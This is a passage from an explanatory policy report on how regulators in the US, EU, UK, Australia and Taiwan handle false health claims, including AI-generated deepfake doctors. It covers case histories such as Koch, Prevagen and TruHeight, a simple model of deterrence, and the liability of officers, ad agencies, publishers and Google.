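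The amount of evidence required depends on the claim. The 1984 statement lists six factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of obtaining the evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. It includes benefits and cost because requiring expensive proof can keep true information from consumers. A real cure for diabetes, for example, would be enormously valuable and expensive to test. But a false claim could lead someone to stop taking insulin, and no expert would accept a complete lack of testing.

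An advertiser who refers to evidence must have at least the evidence the advertisement describes. For example, the FTC's advice to businesses explains that someone who advertises that two out of three doctors recommend a painkiller needs a reliable survey showing this. The berry video also makes this kind of claim because it presents a doctor's professional judgement, but no doctor made that judgement.

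For health claims, the FTC generally asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence". This means tests, studies or other evidence from qualified people working objectively with methods their profession accepts. The FTC's order in *Bristol-Myers Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (Second Circuit, 1984), a case about painkillers, required this kind of evidence for ordinary claims about what the products did. It set stricter terms for some claims that science had established that one product was better than another. Customers' testimonials don't count, because people may feel better for reasons unrelated to the product.

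The phrase "competent and reliable" is open to interpretation, and in 2010 the FTC tried to make it more specific. In settlements with Nestlé over a children's drink and Iovate over weight-loss and cold remedies, it required at least two well-controlled human trials by independent researchers before the companies could make certain claims again. It then brought a case against POM Wonderful, which had advertised pomegranate juice for heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The FTC's lawyers wanted POM to get FDA approval before making further disease claims, but the commissioners decided that two randomised controlled trials would be enough. In these trials, researchers assign people by chance to receive the product or a comparison such as a placebo.

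POM appealed, and in 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the company's advertising was deceptive but held that the FTC had not justified requiring two trials for every disease claim. Commercial speech has some constitutional protection in the US, and a company with one large, well-run trial might have something true and useful to tell people. The court left a requirement of one trial in place and, as the National Association of Attorneys General notes, did not rule out the FTC justifying two in a future case.

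The amount of proof required is still disputed. Under the FTC staff's 2022 guidance, health claims generally need support from randomised controlled trials. Kelley Drye, a firm that advises advertisers, thought this made a flexible standard rigid, and welcomed the NextMed order because it did not prescribe a particular type of test. Advertisers must still have evidence before they advertise, as Lewis (2026) confirms in *Advertising Claims Substantiation*.

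These disputes matter to companies like POM that have paid for research. The berry seller has no evidence, so he would lose under any version of the standard. Most sellers who use synthetic doctors are probably in the same position.

### Unlawful until approved

Under a substantiation rule, a seller can advertise a health claim before a regulator reviews the evidence for it. For foods, including supplements, the EU's Regulation 1924/2006 instead requires the European Commission to approve a health claim before a company uses it in a commercial communication. An official can then check a new claim against the list of permitted claims without consulting a scientific expert.

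That list took years to produce. Companies sent their national governments the claims they wanted to make, and the governments passed about 44,000 on to the Commission. Many were the same claim in different words, so the Commission merged them into 4,637 entries. By mid-2011 the European Food Safety Authority had assessed 2,758 of these. Applicants had withdrawn another 331, and the Commission had put the remaining 1,548 on hold. The scientists asked whether the substance was clearly defined, whether the effect was good for people, and whether studies in humans showed that the substance caused the effect. About one entry in five passed. In 2012 the Commission authorised 222 claims, covering nearly 500 of the entries.

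The entries on hold concerned botanicals (plants and plant extracts). EU medicines law lets companies register some herbal medicines based on long traditional use, but the food scientists wanted human studies for claims about the same plants. The Commission suspended the work in 2010 while it considered this inconsistency. More than 2,000 claims ended up on hold, including some that the scientists had already assessed. Transitional rules let companies keep using some of them, and many supplement claims therefore stayed in use without the approval that the regulation was meant to require.

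In April 2025 the EU's Court of Justice limited this exception. A German trade association had sued the company Novel Nutriology for advertising that saffron extract improved mood and melon extract reduced stress. The Court ruled that a botanical claim remains unlawful while the Commission's assessment is unfinished, unless the claim meets the transitional rules.

EU food law forbids any claim that a food treats or cures a disease, so the berry video's "cures diabetes" could never get onto the list. The seller would have a better chance with "helps maintain normal blood sugar", which is a claim about how the body functions. Because it concerns a plant extract, that claim might be among those still on hold. Officials would then have to work out whether the transitional rules cover it, which is much harder than checking a list.

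The United States uses pre-authorisation for medicines. Manufacturers have had to show the FDA that new drugs are safe since 1938 and effective since 1962. FDA Consumer describes the advantage when discussing later laws on food additives: once manufacturers had to do the safety research themselves, "a problem of unmanageable size was made manageable". US law generally treats a product sold as a cure for a disease as a drug, even if it is made from berries. The seller in the example is therefore also selling an unapproved drug, so the FDA can act without disproving his claim.

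### Banning the doctor from the advertisement

A regulator can also act on who is making a claim, regardless of what it says. The EU's 2006 regulation forbids health claims for foods that refer to the recommendation of an individual doctor or health professional, and Britain kept this rule after leaving the EU. UK law also forbids medicine advertisements to the public that refer to recommendations by scientists, health professionals or celebrities. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Advertising Code bars health professionals from endorsing medicines in advertisements to the public. The ban covers many products that other countries sell as food supplements. Australian advertisers also need permission to refer to serious diseases such as diabetes.

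These are per se bans, so an official who sees a doctor recommending a supplement in a British advertisement doesn't have to find out whether the supplement works, what the seller believed, or whether the doctor is real. Not having to prove that the doctor is fake makes the bans unusually useful against synthetic doctors, because a good deepfake can be difficult to detect. A seller who argued that an invented doctor is not a health professional, and so falls outside the rule, would have to admit that he had deceived his customers about the doctor.

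Impersonation law offers much less protection. *Deepfake 'doctors'* (2026), a note by the British law firm CMS on the Taylor-Robinson videos, lists privacy, false endorsement and defamation among the rights involved, but these protect only real people.

Endorsement bans also stop real specialists from recommending effective products in advertisements. Britain and Australia accept this drawback, but a ban that broad would be hard to defend in the US, where truthful commercial speech has constitutional protection.

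California's narrower ban, AB 489, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It forbids AI tools from using titles, letters after a name, or phrases that falsely imply a medical licence. The boards that license health professionals enforce it, and each violation is a separate offence, according to *California’s AB 489 Signed into Law*, a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy. The obvious target is a chatbot that introduces itself as "Dr" and gives advice. Developers have to change interfaces and marketing that could make people think they are receiving care from a licensed professional.

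The berry video is a less certain case. Someone used an AI tool to make it, but viewers see a recorded advertisement for berries, not an AI service that offers them care. A licensing board could argue that the synthetic doctor gives AI-generated medical advice under a false title. The seller could reply that the law regulates AI systems and that he only posted a video. Even if the board won, it could not revoke the seller's licence, its most familiar penalty, because he doesn't have one.

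### A thousand versions

Now suppose the seller makes a thousand versions, which cost about $10,000 at the Chinese marketing company's price of about $10 per video. Some change only the doctor's face. Others replace "cures" with "reverses", "ends your need for insulin" or "supports healthy sugar levels". The key issue is then how much work each extra version makes for the regulator.

| Standard | Work on the original video | Work on each new version | How a seller might avoid it |
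|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to deceive | Prove what the seller believed | Little for the same seller, but a new inquiry for each new one | Claim to believe it |
| Falsity | Prove that the extract does not cure diabetes | Little if the meaning stays the same, more if it changes | Use vaguer wording |
| Substantiation | Demand the seller's evidence and assess it | Decide what the new wording implies | Hide, or sell under another name |
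| Pre-authorisation | Check the list of permitted claims | Check the list again | Use a botanical claim that is on hold |
| Ban on doctors' endorsements | Notice that a doctor is recommending the product | Notice it again | Use a grandmother or a healer |

Requiring substantiation can work fairly well against a thousand versions of a claim if they all come from the same seller. The FTC can demand his evidence once, and a single order can forbid him to make any similar claim without proof. But the FTC still has to establish what the advertisements mean, and lawyers could hardly argue about a thousand of them one at a time. In the POM case, the FTC challenged 43 advertisements and items of publicity, few enough to argue about individually. The first judge found 19 of them deceptive, and the commissioners added others.

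If a thousand affiliates each post one version of a claim, the FTC may need to send each of them a separate demand for evidence. In the 1970s, it sent similar demands to many companies in an industry, all of them established businesses with addresses. It abandoned these "rounds" in 1984 because they had been expensive for everyone and had helped enforcement little or no more than individual requests.

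Pre-authorisation and endorsement bans are better suited to large numbers of advertisements because the regulator can make most decisions from the advertisement alone. Software could do much of the sorting by comparing claims with the permitted list or flagging a person in a white coat who recommends a product, though people would still have to check the difficult cases. When the EU merged 44,000 submissions, it found about a tenth as many different claims as wordings, so even a thousand berry videos might repeat a small number of claims.

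Both approaches can fail when the seller changes the kind of content rather than the wording. An endorsement ban does not cover a video of an AI-generated grandmother, but pre-authorisation does if the video advertises a food or supplement. Neither approach, nor the substantiation rule, applies to a video with no commercial purpose.

Ruling quickly that a video is unlawful also doesn't remove it or identify who made it. In 1926 an FTC commissioner complained that sellers of fake weight-loss cures would "fold their tents and silently vanish" once the authorities found them, then start again elsewhere under a new name. The berry seller can do the same by opening a new account.

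## Why has enforcement run behind the claims?

In July 1926 the FTC brought its first case over a weight-loss product, a cream called McGowan's Reducine that supposedly dissolved fat wherever the buyer rubbed it in. The agency has since taken at least 268 actions over weight-loss claims, according to *The Hundred Years War*, a history written for the Food and Drug Law Institute by Cleland, who worked at the FTC for thirty years. These actions returned millions of dollars to customers, but weight-loss fraud was still the most common consumer fraud in the FTC's 2017 survey, affecting about 6.5 million people. The estimate from the 2005 survey was 4.8 million.

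There might have been even more victims without the 268 actions. But the agency has always handled few cases relative to the number of sellers, and a seller who refuses to settle can keep one case going for years.

### The cost of one contested case

William Koch, the Detroit doctor whose case histories the FTC's experts criticized, should have been easy to stop. He described his cancer treatment, Glyoxylide, as one part active ingredient in a trillion parts water. Chemists who tested the ampoules for the government found only distilled water, as Blohm (2006) recounts in *Dr. Koch*.

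The FDA prosecuted Koch under the 1938 act, which did not require proof of intent. The trial began in January 1943 and lasted 18 weeks, with 49 witnesses for the government, 104 for the defence and 9,500 pages of testimony. Three jurors held out for acquittal. A second trial in 1946 took even longer and collapsed when a juror fell ill after five days of deliberation. FDA's *Alleged misbranding of Glyoxylide, Benzoquinone, and Malonide*, the official notice, records that the case ended without a verdict. The agency had decided that a third trial would be enormously expensive and that it might well lose. In 1948 TIME's *Medicine* column reported that Koch was still in business in Detroit and took in about $100,000 a year.

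The FTC had more success. In 1942 it obtained a preliminary injunction that stopped Koch from advertising his products as cures while the main case continued. That case produced over 7,500 pages of testimony. In July 1953 the Sixth Circuit upheld the FTC's order on appeal in *Koch et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1953). By then Koch's company had dissolved, so the order covered only Koch and his brother. It did not cover Koch's book about the treatment, which the judges regarded as opinion rather than advertising, although it contained case histories and photographs of patients.

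Much of the work came from the 150 case histories. To answer one, an expert had to establish whether the patient ever had the disease, what other treatment the patient had received, and whether the symptoms might have gone away on their own. A seller with a language model could write 150 case histories in an afternoon. A witness would still have to vouch for them under oath, which offers some protection, but the agency's experts would have to read them all.

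The case against Carter's Little Liver Pills took longer. The company advertised that the pills, a laxative, would "wake up" the flow of bile and relieve dozens of ailments, including listlessness and a bad disposition. The FTC filed its complaint on 28 May 1943. According to TIME's *Medicine* column, the agency held 142 hearings in six cities before it issued its first order.

A court then threw the order out because the hearing examiner had not let the company question three of the government's medical experts freely. One of the three had died by the time the hearings resumed, so the examiner had to strike out all his testimony. The FTC issued a new order in October 1956, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it in *Carter Products, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1959), 16 years after the complaint. The FTC told the judges that the company was still making false claims.

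Both cases predate the substantiation rule, but the case over Prevagen, a supplement sold for memory loss, shows how much a company can still contest under that rule. The FTC and New York State sued the supplement's maker, Quincy Bioscience, on 9 January 2017. A judge dismissed the case that September, and an appeals court revived it in February 2019. The jury trial did not begin until February 2024.

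The jury decided that the company lacked adequate evidence for all eight claims at issue. But it found only two materially misleading under New York law, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). In November 2024 the judge nonetheless banned all eight claims nationwide, and both sides appealed. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) shows that the appeals court heard arguments in February 2026 and had not ruled by 30 June, nearly nine and a half years after the complaint.

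| Case | Complaint or first court action | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koch (FTC) | 1942 | Appeals court upheld the order, 1953 | About 11 years |
| Carter's Little Liver Pills | 1943 | Appeals court upheld the second order, 1959 | 16 years |
| Prevagen | January 2017 | Injunction in November 2024, appeal undecided in June 2026 | Almost 8 years to the injunction |

These are extreme examples. Most sellers settle, and courts can move quickly when the FTC asks them to. The FTC sued a group of mortgage-assistance companies on 26 May 2026 and got a temporary restraining order the next day. Such emergency orders suit schemes that take people's money and give them nothing. They are harder to get when the seller has a real product and an expert who will defend it.

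A few long cases also take up a larger share of a small agency's staff. At the end of June 2026 the FTC had 56 injunction and refund cases in the federal courts, on subjects from company mergers to used cars, and another 51 in which it was mostly defending itself. Seven of its lawyers were assigned to the Prevagen case.

### Letters, sweeps and notices

A warning letter costs far less than a lawsuit. An official finds a claim, writes to the seller and threatens further action. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, the FTC had sent hundreds of these letters and filed several lawsuits during the COVID-19 pandemic by September 2020. These counts measure the agency's effort, but not how many sellers removed their claims or moved them to another page.

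A letter objecting to a health claim works if the seller fears what will follow. In October 2012, the FDA wrote to Quincy Bioscience, objecting that the company was promoting Prevagen as a treatment for disease. The consumer group Truth in Advertising wrote to the company about its memory claims in 2015 and got no reply, according to the group's timeline, *Prevagen*. The company was still defending those claims in court more than a decade after the FDA's letter.

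In a sweep, the FTC announces several cases on one theme together. Cleland considers sweeps one of the agency's most effective tools because the publicity warns customers and other sellers. In Operation Waistline, a 1997 sweep, seven companies agreed to pay a total of $787,500 over weight-loss claims. The FTC estimated at the time that Americans spent $6 billion a year on weight-loss products and services sold with misleading claims. The payments came to about 13 cents per $1,000 of that annual spending.

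The FTC later examined 300 weight-loss advertisements from 2001 and found that almost 40% made at least one obviously false claim. Such claims were more common than in a sample from about ten years earlier. Operation Waistline may have stopped some sellers, but it didn't rid the market of false claims.

Later sweeps brought in more money. In 2011 the FTC sued ten operators who advertised açai berry products on websites made to look like news reports. Courts entered judgments of nearly $33 million, of which the agency recovered about $5.5 million, or a sixth. The best result came in 2014 from the maker of Sensa, a powder that people sprinkled on food to lose weight. The company paid $26.5 million, almost all of which went back to customers, but this was about 7% of its sales, which had exceeded $364 million.

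A notice of penalty offences is a stronger warning. The FTC sends a company a list of practices that it ruled deceptive in an earlier case. If the company then knowingly engages in one of them, it can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The agency's weight-loss notice, reissued in 2022, covers claims made without a reasonable basis and testimonials that falsely suggest their results are typical.

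In principle, this tool suits generated advertising because each additional video could increase the seller's penalty. If a court counted each of a thousand videos as a violation, the maximum would be about $53 million. But a court would be unlikely to impose the maximum on a small shop. The FTC must also know where to send the notice, which rules out anonymous accounts. And according to Cleland, the agency had never used the weight-loss notice to seek a penalty.

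### What AMG Capital changed

Section 13(b) of the FTC Act allows the agency to ask a federal court for a permanent injunction, an order that can forbid future deception. For decades, courts also used the section to make sellers refund customers, and the FTC routinely asked for refunds in weight-loss cases. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about payday loans, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the section did not authorise courts to order sellers to return the money.

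The decision also affected pending cases. In September 2021 the judge in the Prevagen case dismissed the FTC's claim for money. New York could still seek penalties and the company's profits under state law, but the judge refused both. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he reasoned that losing all eight health claims at once was "not a trivial event" because the company had built up years of goodwill around them.

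Cleland argues that an order that recovers no money does little or nothing to deter other sellers. He also thinks the decision changed which cases the FTC chooses. He writes that under both the Biden and Trump administrations, the agency moved away from health products towards frauds such as fake business opportunities, where its power to collect money is secure. He describes recent weight-loss enforcement as "almost non-existent".

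Cleland spent twenty years as an assistant director of the FTC division that polices advertising, so he may feel its decline more keenly than most. The agency still brings health cases. In June 2026, it sued the supplement company Amare Global over health claims that allegedly relied on deficient clinical studies. But sellers now have less to fear from losing in court, so they have less reason to offer money in a settlement.

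The FTC can still recover money in some cases, such as when a seller breaks one of its specific rules. One such rule, the Reviews and Testimonials Rule, took effect in October 2024 and forbids fake reviews.

### TruHeight

TruHeight, a supplement brand owned by the Nevada company Vanilla Chip, has advertised since at least 2020 that its products help children and teenagers grow taller. It called one of them "The Only Supplement Clinically Proven to Help Height Growth". The FTC announced a case against the company and its two founders, Eden Stelmach and Justin Rapoport, in April 2026.

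The company's clinical proof was a single study that it had paid for. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's summary, the FTC objected that the study was too small and too short, with 32 participants followed for six months. The FTC also objected that the researchers did not properly randomise participants or control for sleep and diet, and that they tested only one of the company's products. Children grow anyway, so a study without a sound comparison can't show that a supplement made any difference.

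Until at least November 2024, the company's website also carried several thousand five-star reviews that its employees had written, according to the FTC. One testimonial claimed twelve inches of growth in six months. The company offered real customers free or discounted products for five-star reviews. On its Facebook and Instagram pages, automated accounts posing as ordinary users posted comments written by software.

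The final order, which the FTC approved by two votes to none, imposes a $4 million judgment. The company and its founders have to pay only $750,000 because they showed they could not afford the rest. The order forbids them to invent reviewers, buy favourable reviews or make health claims without competent and reliable scientific evidence. Each violation could cost them up to $53,088.

The FTC could more easily prove that employees had written customer reviews, which took records of who wrote them, than that the height claims lacked support, which meant explaining what was wrong with a study. The new rule also gave it a secure way to seek money after *AMG Capital*. A generated "customer" who praises a supplement she never took would probably break the same rule, whether or not the supplement works. The rule less clearly covers a synthetic doctor who recommends the supplement without claiming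 to have used it.

TruHeight was unusually easy to pursue because it had a company name, two known owners and employees who could be questioned. Even so, it had been selling its products for more than five years when the FTC announced the case.

### When is a seller deterred?

A simple model helps explain why a $750,000 payment might not worry other sellers. A seller who cares only about money is deterred when the chance of a sanction, multiplied by its size, exceeds the gain from the false claim.

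Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 sellers make false health claims and a regulator brings 20 cases a year. Each seller has a 1% chance of facing a case in a given year. If every case costs the seller $750,000, the expected sanction is $7,500 a year. Anyone who makes more than that from false claims still profits on average. At a profit of $10 per sale, a seller would cover the expected sanction with 750 sales a year, or about two a day.

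The other rows change one assumption at a time, except for the last, which combines two.

| Illustrative assumption | Chance of paying | Payment | Expected sanction per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cases, 2,000 sellers | 1% | $750,000 | $7,500 |
| Only 200 sellers | 10% | $750,000 | $75,000 |
| 20,000 sellers | 0.1% | $750,000 | $750 |
| Seller pays a full $4 million judgment | 1% | $4 million | $40,000 |
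| Court can order no payment | 1% | $0 | $0, plus lost sales |
| Nine in ten sellers vanish before paying | 0.1% | $750,000 | $750 |
| 20,000 sellers, and nine in ten vanish | 0.01% | $750,000 | $75 |

At $10 each, $75 would buy seven videos.

The regulator could also try to raise the odds that sellers are penalized. To deter sellers who each gain $100,000, it would have to make their chance of paying $750,000 more than 13%. With 2,000 sellers, that means about 267 cases a year. The FTC's 195 weight-loss actions since 1990 average between five and six a year.

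Real regulators don't choose their targets at random. If all 20 cases went to the 100 largest sellers, each would have a 20% chance of a case and an expected sanction of $150,000. This is a sensible approach, but the other 1,900 sellers would face no risk of a case.

The rows with 20,000 sellers also leave out competition between sellers. If they compete for a fixed amount of customers' money, ten times as many sellers would each gain only a tenth as much. If *C* is the number of cases, *S* the payment in each, *N* the number of sellers and *M* their total gain, the average seller is deterred when *C* × *S* / *N* > *M* / *N*. *N* cancels out, leaving *C* × *S* > *M*, so deterrence depends, on average, on whether total sanctions exceed total gains.

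This corrects the idea that more sellers automatically means less deterrence, but it doesn't help the regulator much in practice. If a tenth of the $6 billion that the FTC estimated in 1997 was profit, *M* would be $600 million, and the agency would need 800 cases a year at $750,000 each. *S* also rarely stays the same when sellers get smaller. Ten people who each make $50,000 a year can't pay $750,000 apiece, so a market of many small sellers yields less money per case and takes just as many investigations.

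The model leaves out legal fees, prison, embarrassment and the fact that many people obey the law without calculating. It also assumes that sellers know the odds, but a well-publicised case may lead them to overestimate the risk. These considerations apply mostly to people with a business and a reputation to protect.

### One product, many shops

The Prevagen judge thought an injunction was a serious blow because Quincy Bioscience would lose goodwill, but the shops that sell fake eye treatments in Taiwan have no goodwill to lose. Chen's *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled* describes how scammers have used the identity of Da-Wen Lu, a glaucoma specialist, since at least 2022. They first advertised eye drops that supposedly cured almost every eye disease. In March 2026 they used AI-edited versions of him to sell supplements for dry eyes and the heart.

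Reporters at the Taiwan FactCheck Center looked up the registration records of three websites that sold the same products under Lu's name. All three web addresses were registered for only one year, and all three sites used a privacy service that hid who ran them. The records listed locations in the Chinese provinces of Shanxi and Fujian and in the US state of Arizona, though a registration in Arizona doesn't mean that anyone there is involved. Lu told the reporters that the same product often appears on many sites, each with different deepfake videos.

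When a regulator closes one of these shops, the seller loses little more than the price of a new web address. The seller keeps the product, the supplier and the videos, and can reopen quickly. Jin-Shing Chen, chief of surgery at National Taiwan University Hospital, has counted more than a dozen campaigns that used his name. One fake shows him offering to subsidise lozenges for pulmonary fibrosis with his own money. He says a new video appears as soon as someone removes the last, and he has put up a notice outside his clinic saying he does not sell medicine.

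Some patients bring the products to Lu's clinic to ask whether they should take them. Most of the labels list China as the place of manufacture. Doctors have reported the scams to the police, but anonymous operators abroad are largely beyond the reach of Taiwanese law. The FTC has a similar difficulty. Its authority extends to foreign sellers whose marketing leads to sales in the United States, but an order against a seller in Fujian is of little use unless someone there enforces it. Cleland notes that the FTC's international cooperation on weight-loss fraud has so far involved only Canada and Mexico.

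### Can regulators automate the work?

Regulators can use AI too. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority uses it to search online advertisements for likely breaches of its rules instead of waiting for complaints. If an official needed five minutes to check each of the 1,200 videos the Chinese marketing company makes in a day, the work would take 100 hours, more than twelve people could do in an eight-hour day. Software can screen every video and pass only the suspicious ones to officials.

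How much AI monitoring narrows the gap depends on what was slowing the regulator down. The Prevagen advertisements ran on national television, so the FTC didn't need AI to find them. The case took years because of disputes over evidence, procedure and remedies, which a faster search would not have settled. Monitoring helps more with simple rules, such as a ban on doctors' endorsements, provided that platforms remove the advertisements the software finds. Sellers can still upload replacements, so the regulator has to keep searching.

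Software may be more useful for identifying which accounts belong together. In June 2026 the Taiwan FactCheck Center and the country's National Institute of Cyber Security analysed 74 YouTube channels that regularly posted videos of AI-generated doctors. Almost all followed the same template, and nearly two-thirds had names that drew on the same few words, such as "health" and "retirement". Some with Chinese names had Vietnamese, Polish or Portuguese words in their permanent account handles, which suggests that they were created in bulk for other audiences. Fifteen of the channels abruptly switched from health to subjects such as government subsidies and wars.

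Chen does not say how many people ran the 74 channels. If five people ran them, a regulator that could prove the connection could bring five cases instead of 74, each large enough to justify the cost. Similar templates are weak evidence of common ownership, though, because these creators copy each other so much. One channel examined closely, "Peaceful Retirement Life", gave no website, social media account or contact details. If it earned advertising money, YouTube must have known where to send the payments.

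## Who besides the seller has been held responsible?

Even an anonymous seller needs other people to run the business, write the advertisement, recommend the product and publish the claim. US law has held all of them responsible at one time or another, but the government has to prove very different things about each.

### Company officers

Dotterweich was president and general manager of the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although no evidence showed that he knew about the shipments.

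In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Under the 1938 act, anyone with "a responsible share" in an unlawful shipment commits a misdemeanour, whatever they knew or intended. Justice Felix Frankfurter admitted that this could be hard on people who meant no harm. But he reasoned that a manager can at least find out what the company is shipping, while the public is "wholly helpless". A manager who holds a signed guaranty that the goods comply with the act escapes the penalty. The guaranty must give the name and address of a supplier living in the United States, so prosecutors can still find the supplier. Justice Frank Murphy dissented because he thought guilt was personal and Congress had not clearly said otherwise.

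Frankfurter declined to define a responsible share, and the Court returned to the question in *United States v. Park* (1975), which concerned sanitation rather than labeling. FDA inspectors had found rodent droppings in a Baltimore warehouse owned by Acme Markets, a chain with 874 shops. Its president, John Park, said he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. But the FDA had written to him about a Philadelphia warehouse the year before, and he admitted that largely the same people were responsible for both.

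The Court upheld Park's conviction, for which he was fined $50 on each of five counts. Prosecutors have to show that an officer had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and failed to do so. The officer can argue in response that he was powerless. The Court cited the Kaadt brothers' convictions over their vinegar treatment for diabetes as an earlier application of this rule, so the rule also covers false health claims on labels.

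The legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2025) explains that the offence becomes a felony if the offender intended to defraud or mislead. A previous conviction under the act also makes it a felony. Misdemeanour cases may now become less common. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order under which offences that need no proof of bad intent are "generally disfavored", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *Is This the Death Knell of Strict Liability Crimes*, suggests that the FDA may reconsider which cases it refers for prosecution. The order did not change the act, so a later administration could return to the old approach.

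The FTC's civil cases require some proof of knowledge. In *Federal Trade Commission v. National Urological Group* (2008), a federal court in Georgia held three officers liable for false advertising of diet and erection supplements. The FTC had to show that they took part in the deception or could control the company, and that they either had some knowledge of the deception or were recklessly indifferent to the truth. The officers ran three companies from one office, with only one company's name on the door. The judge treated the three companies as a single enterprise and made each liable for the others' advertisements. This rule helps regulators act against someone who runs the same business under several names, if they can identify that person.

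### Doctors who endorse

The Georgia case also involved a real doctor, Terrill Mark Wright. The advertisements called him "Chief of Staff" of the National Institute for Clinical Weight Loss and "Medical Director" of Warner Laboratories. Neither organisation had ever run a clinical test.

The judge held Wright liable on two grounds. He had helped develop the products and edited the advertisements, knowing that nobody had tested the products in a clinical trial. He had also endorsed a diet pill called Thermalean after reading studies of its ingredients but none of the pill itself. Wright did not dispute the FTC's evidence that a physician would need studies of the product before making many of his claims.

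The FTC's *Expert endorsements* (2014) requires anyone an advertisement presents as an expert to have that expertise and to have used it to evaluate the product. The evaluation must be as thorough as another expert would normally consider necessary.

A doctor who endorses a treatment may not be liable if the company misled them. The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) give the example of a dermatologist who calls an acne treatment "clinically proven". The dermatologist is liable if the company supplied a study with flaws that any dermatologist should have noticed. If the company supplied a sound study but hid a larger, better one in which the treatment failed, only the company is liable.

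### Advertising agencies

An advertising agency is liable if it knew or should have known that a claim was deceptive. In the 1970s, the FTC pursued the maker of the X-11 diet pill, the agency that produced the advertisements and a retailer that ran them. In 2017 it brought a similar case over fake talk shows that promoted two supplements, FlexiPrin and CogniPrin. Mondaq's *FTC alleges slick fake talk show pushed false product claims* reports that the defendants included the seller, an advertising agency, a marketing company and an expert who endorsed the products.

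Marketing Architects, a Minneapolis agency, agreed to pay $2 million in 2018 over radio advertisements for a client's weight-loss products. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC alleged that the agency had used testimonials from people who did not exist. In one, "Jill Moore" said she had lost all her extra weight with a product called Final Trim. The agency had also disguised some of the advertisements as news.

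The FTC cited its 2014 complaint against another Marketing Architects client, the maker of Sensa, a powder sprinkled on food, to show that the agency knew the weight-loss claims lacked support. *FTC Issues a $2 Million Reminder to Ad Agencies*, published by the advertising trade body 4A's, lists this as one of three grounds for concluding that the agency knew. TMCA's *Ad Agency Liability* also links the size of the payment to this history.

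The agency denied knowing about its client's practices, but it told the trade journalist Long (*Ad Agency Settles FTC, Maine AG Complaint*) that it had hired a lawyer with advertising expertise and stopped working with weight-loss companies. Honest weight-loss companies presumably lost its services too.

The settlement order gives Marketing Architects a reason to check future claims. According to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Holding Agencies Accountable* (2018), when the company acts purely as an agency, it can defend itself by showing that it made reasonable inquiries and had no reason to know that a claim lacked evidence. Without the duty to inquire, an agency would be safest never asking its clients for evidence.

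### Publishers

The FTC's 1926 case over McGowan's Reducine, the supposed fat-dissolving cream, also named Womanhood Publishing Corporation, whose magazine *True Romances* had carried the advertisement. The publisher did not contest the case, and the FTC ordered it to stop spreading false weight-loss claims. Cleland writes that the agency has never brought another false-advertising case against a legitimate publisher.

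The FTC Act doesn't exempt publishers, and the US Constitution doesn't protect deceptive advertising. Cleland says publishers may be liable for knowingly running false weight-loss advertisements. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Ad Agency on Hook for $2 Million for Deceptive Weight-loss Promotions* describes a stricter rule, under which publishers, like ad agencies, are responsible for what they should have known. The difference has had little practical effect because the FTC has brought no such case against a publisher since 1926.

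One reason for not holding publishers responsible is press freedom. If officials could penalise a newspaper for its advertisements, they could use that power to punish its reporting. A cautious editor might also refuse truthful health advertisements. The other reason is the cost of checking claims. An advertising agency works closely with its clients and can ask them for studies, but a local newspaper may carry hundreds of advertisements and employ nobody who can assess a clinical trial.

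The main objection is that false claims were easiest to stop at the publisher. Publishers had offices and money, and their staff handled each advertisement before the public saw it. They could also turn away sellers the FTC had never heard of. The cost of checking is a poor excuse for printing that a cream dissolves fat, which anyone can doubt without reading a trial, but a much better one for printing a claim like Prevagen's, which lawyers and scientists have disputed for years.

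But print publishing was less concentrated than this objection implies. After suing seven sellers in Operation Waistline, the FTC wrote to more than 100 publishers that had run their advertisements. Suing all those publishers would have meant far more cases than suing the sellers. The FTC mostly relied on letters and requests for voluntary screening instead. As advertising moved online, a few companies, including Google, took over much of the publishers' role.

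### Google and the Canadian pharmacies

In August 2011 Google agreed to forfeit $500 million for allowing Canadian online pharmacies to advertise prescription drugs to Americans through AdWords, its advertising service. The investigation grew out of an unrelated fraud case against David Whitaker. He had fled to Mexico to escape charges in Rhode Island and started an online pharmacy while hiding in Guadalajara, he told the Associated Press in an interview published by Salon (2012).

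After his arrest in 2008, Whitaker told investigators that Google employees had let him advertise drugs that he obtained overseas and sold without a prescription, according to MPR News' *Con artist who helped Google probe gets 6 years* (2011). He then helped the investigators build fake pharmacy websites. He posed as an agent for drug dealers in recorded calls with Google's sales executives, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Disappoints Users Again With Story Of Illegal Ads* (2012). He spent $200,000 of government money on the advertisements.

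Google had known since 2003 that shipping prescription drugs from Canada to American customers was generally illegal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales*. It blocked ads from pharmacies in other foreign countries but kept accepting them from Canadian ones. It also knew that many of the Canadian pharmacies sold drugs after an online consultation, without requiring a valid prescription, and that some charged extra for this. Until 2009, its staff helped some of these pharmacies improve their ads and websites.

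In *Response of Eric Schmidt, Executive Chairman, Google Inc*, Schmidt told the Senate that the company's managers heard about possible problems with pharmacy advertisements around 2004. The association of US pharmacy boards had written to Google in 2003 and wrote again in 2008.

Google required online pharmacies to be certified, but one of the certifying firms it used let them attest to their own compliance with US law. Some uncertified sellers evaded the check by setting up a campaign for another country and later redirecting it to the United States. Others left out the drug terms that triggered a manual review. Google had chosen to accept certified Canadian pharmacies, so they didn't need to evade its checks. Schmidt attributed that choice to "a number of company decisions" and said that Google had disciplined nobody over those advertisements, although it had disciplined or dismissed several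 employees for breaking other advertising policies.

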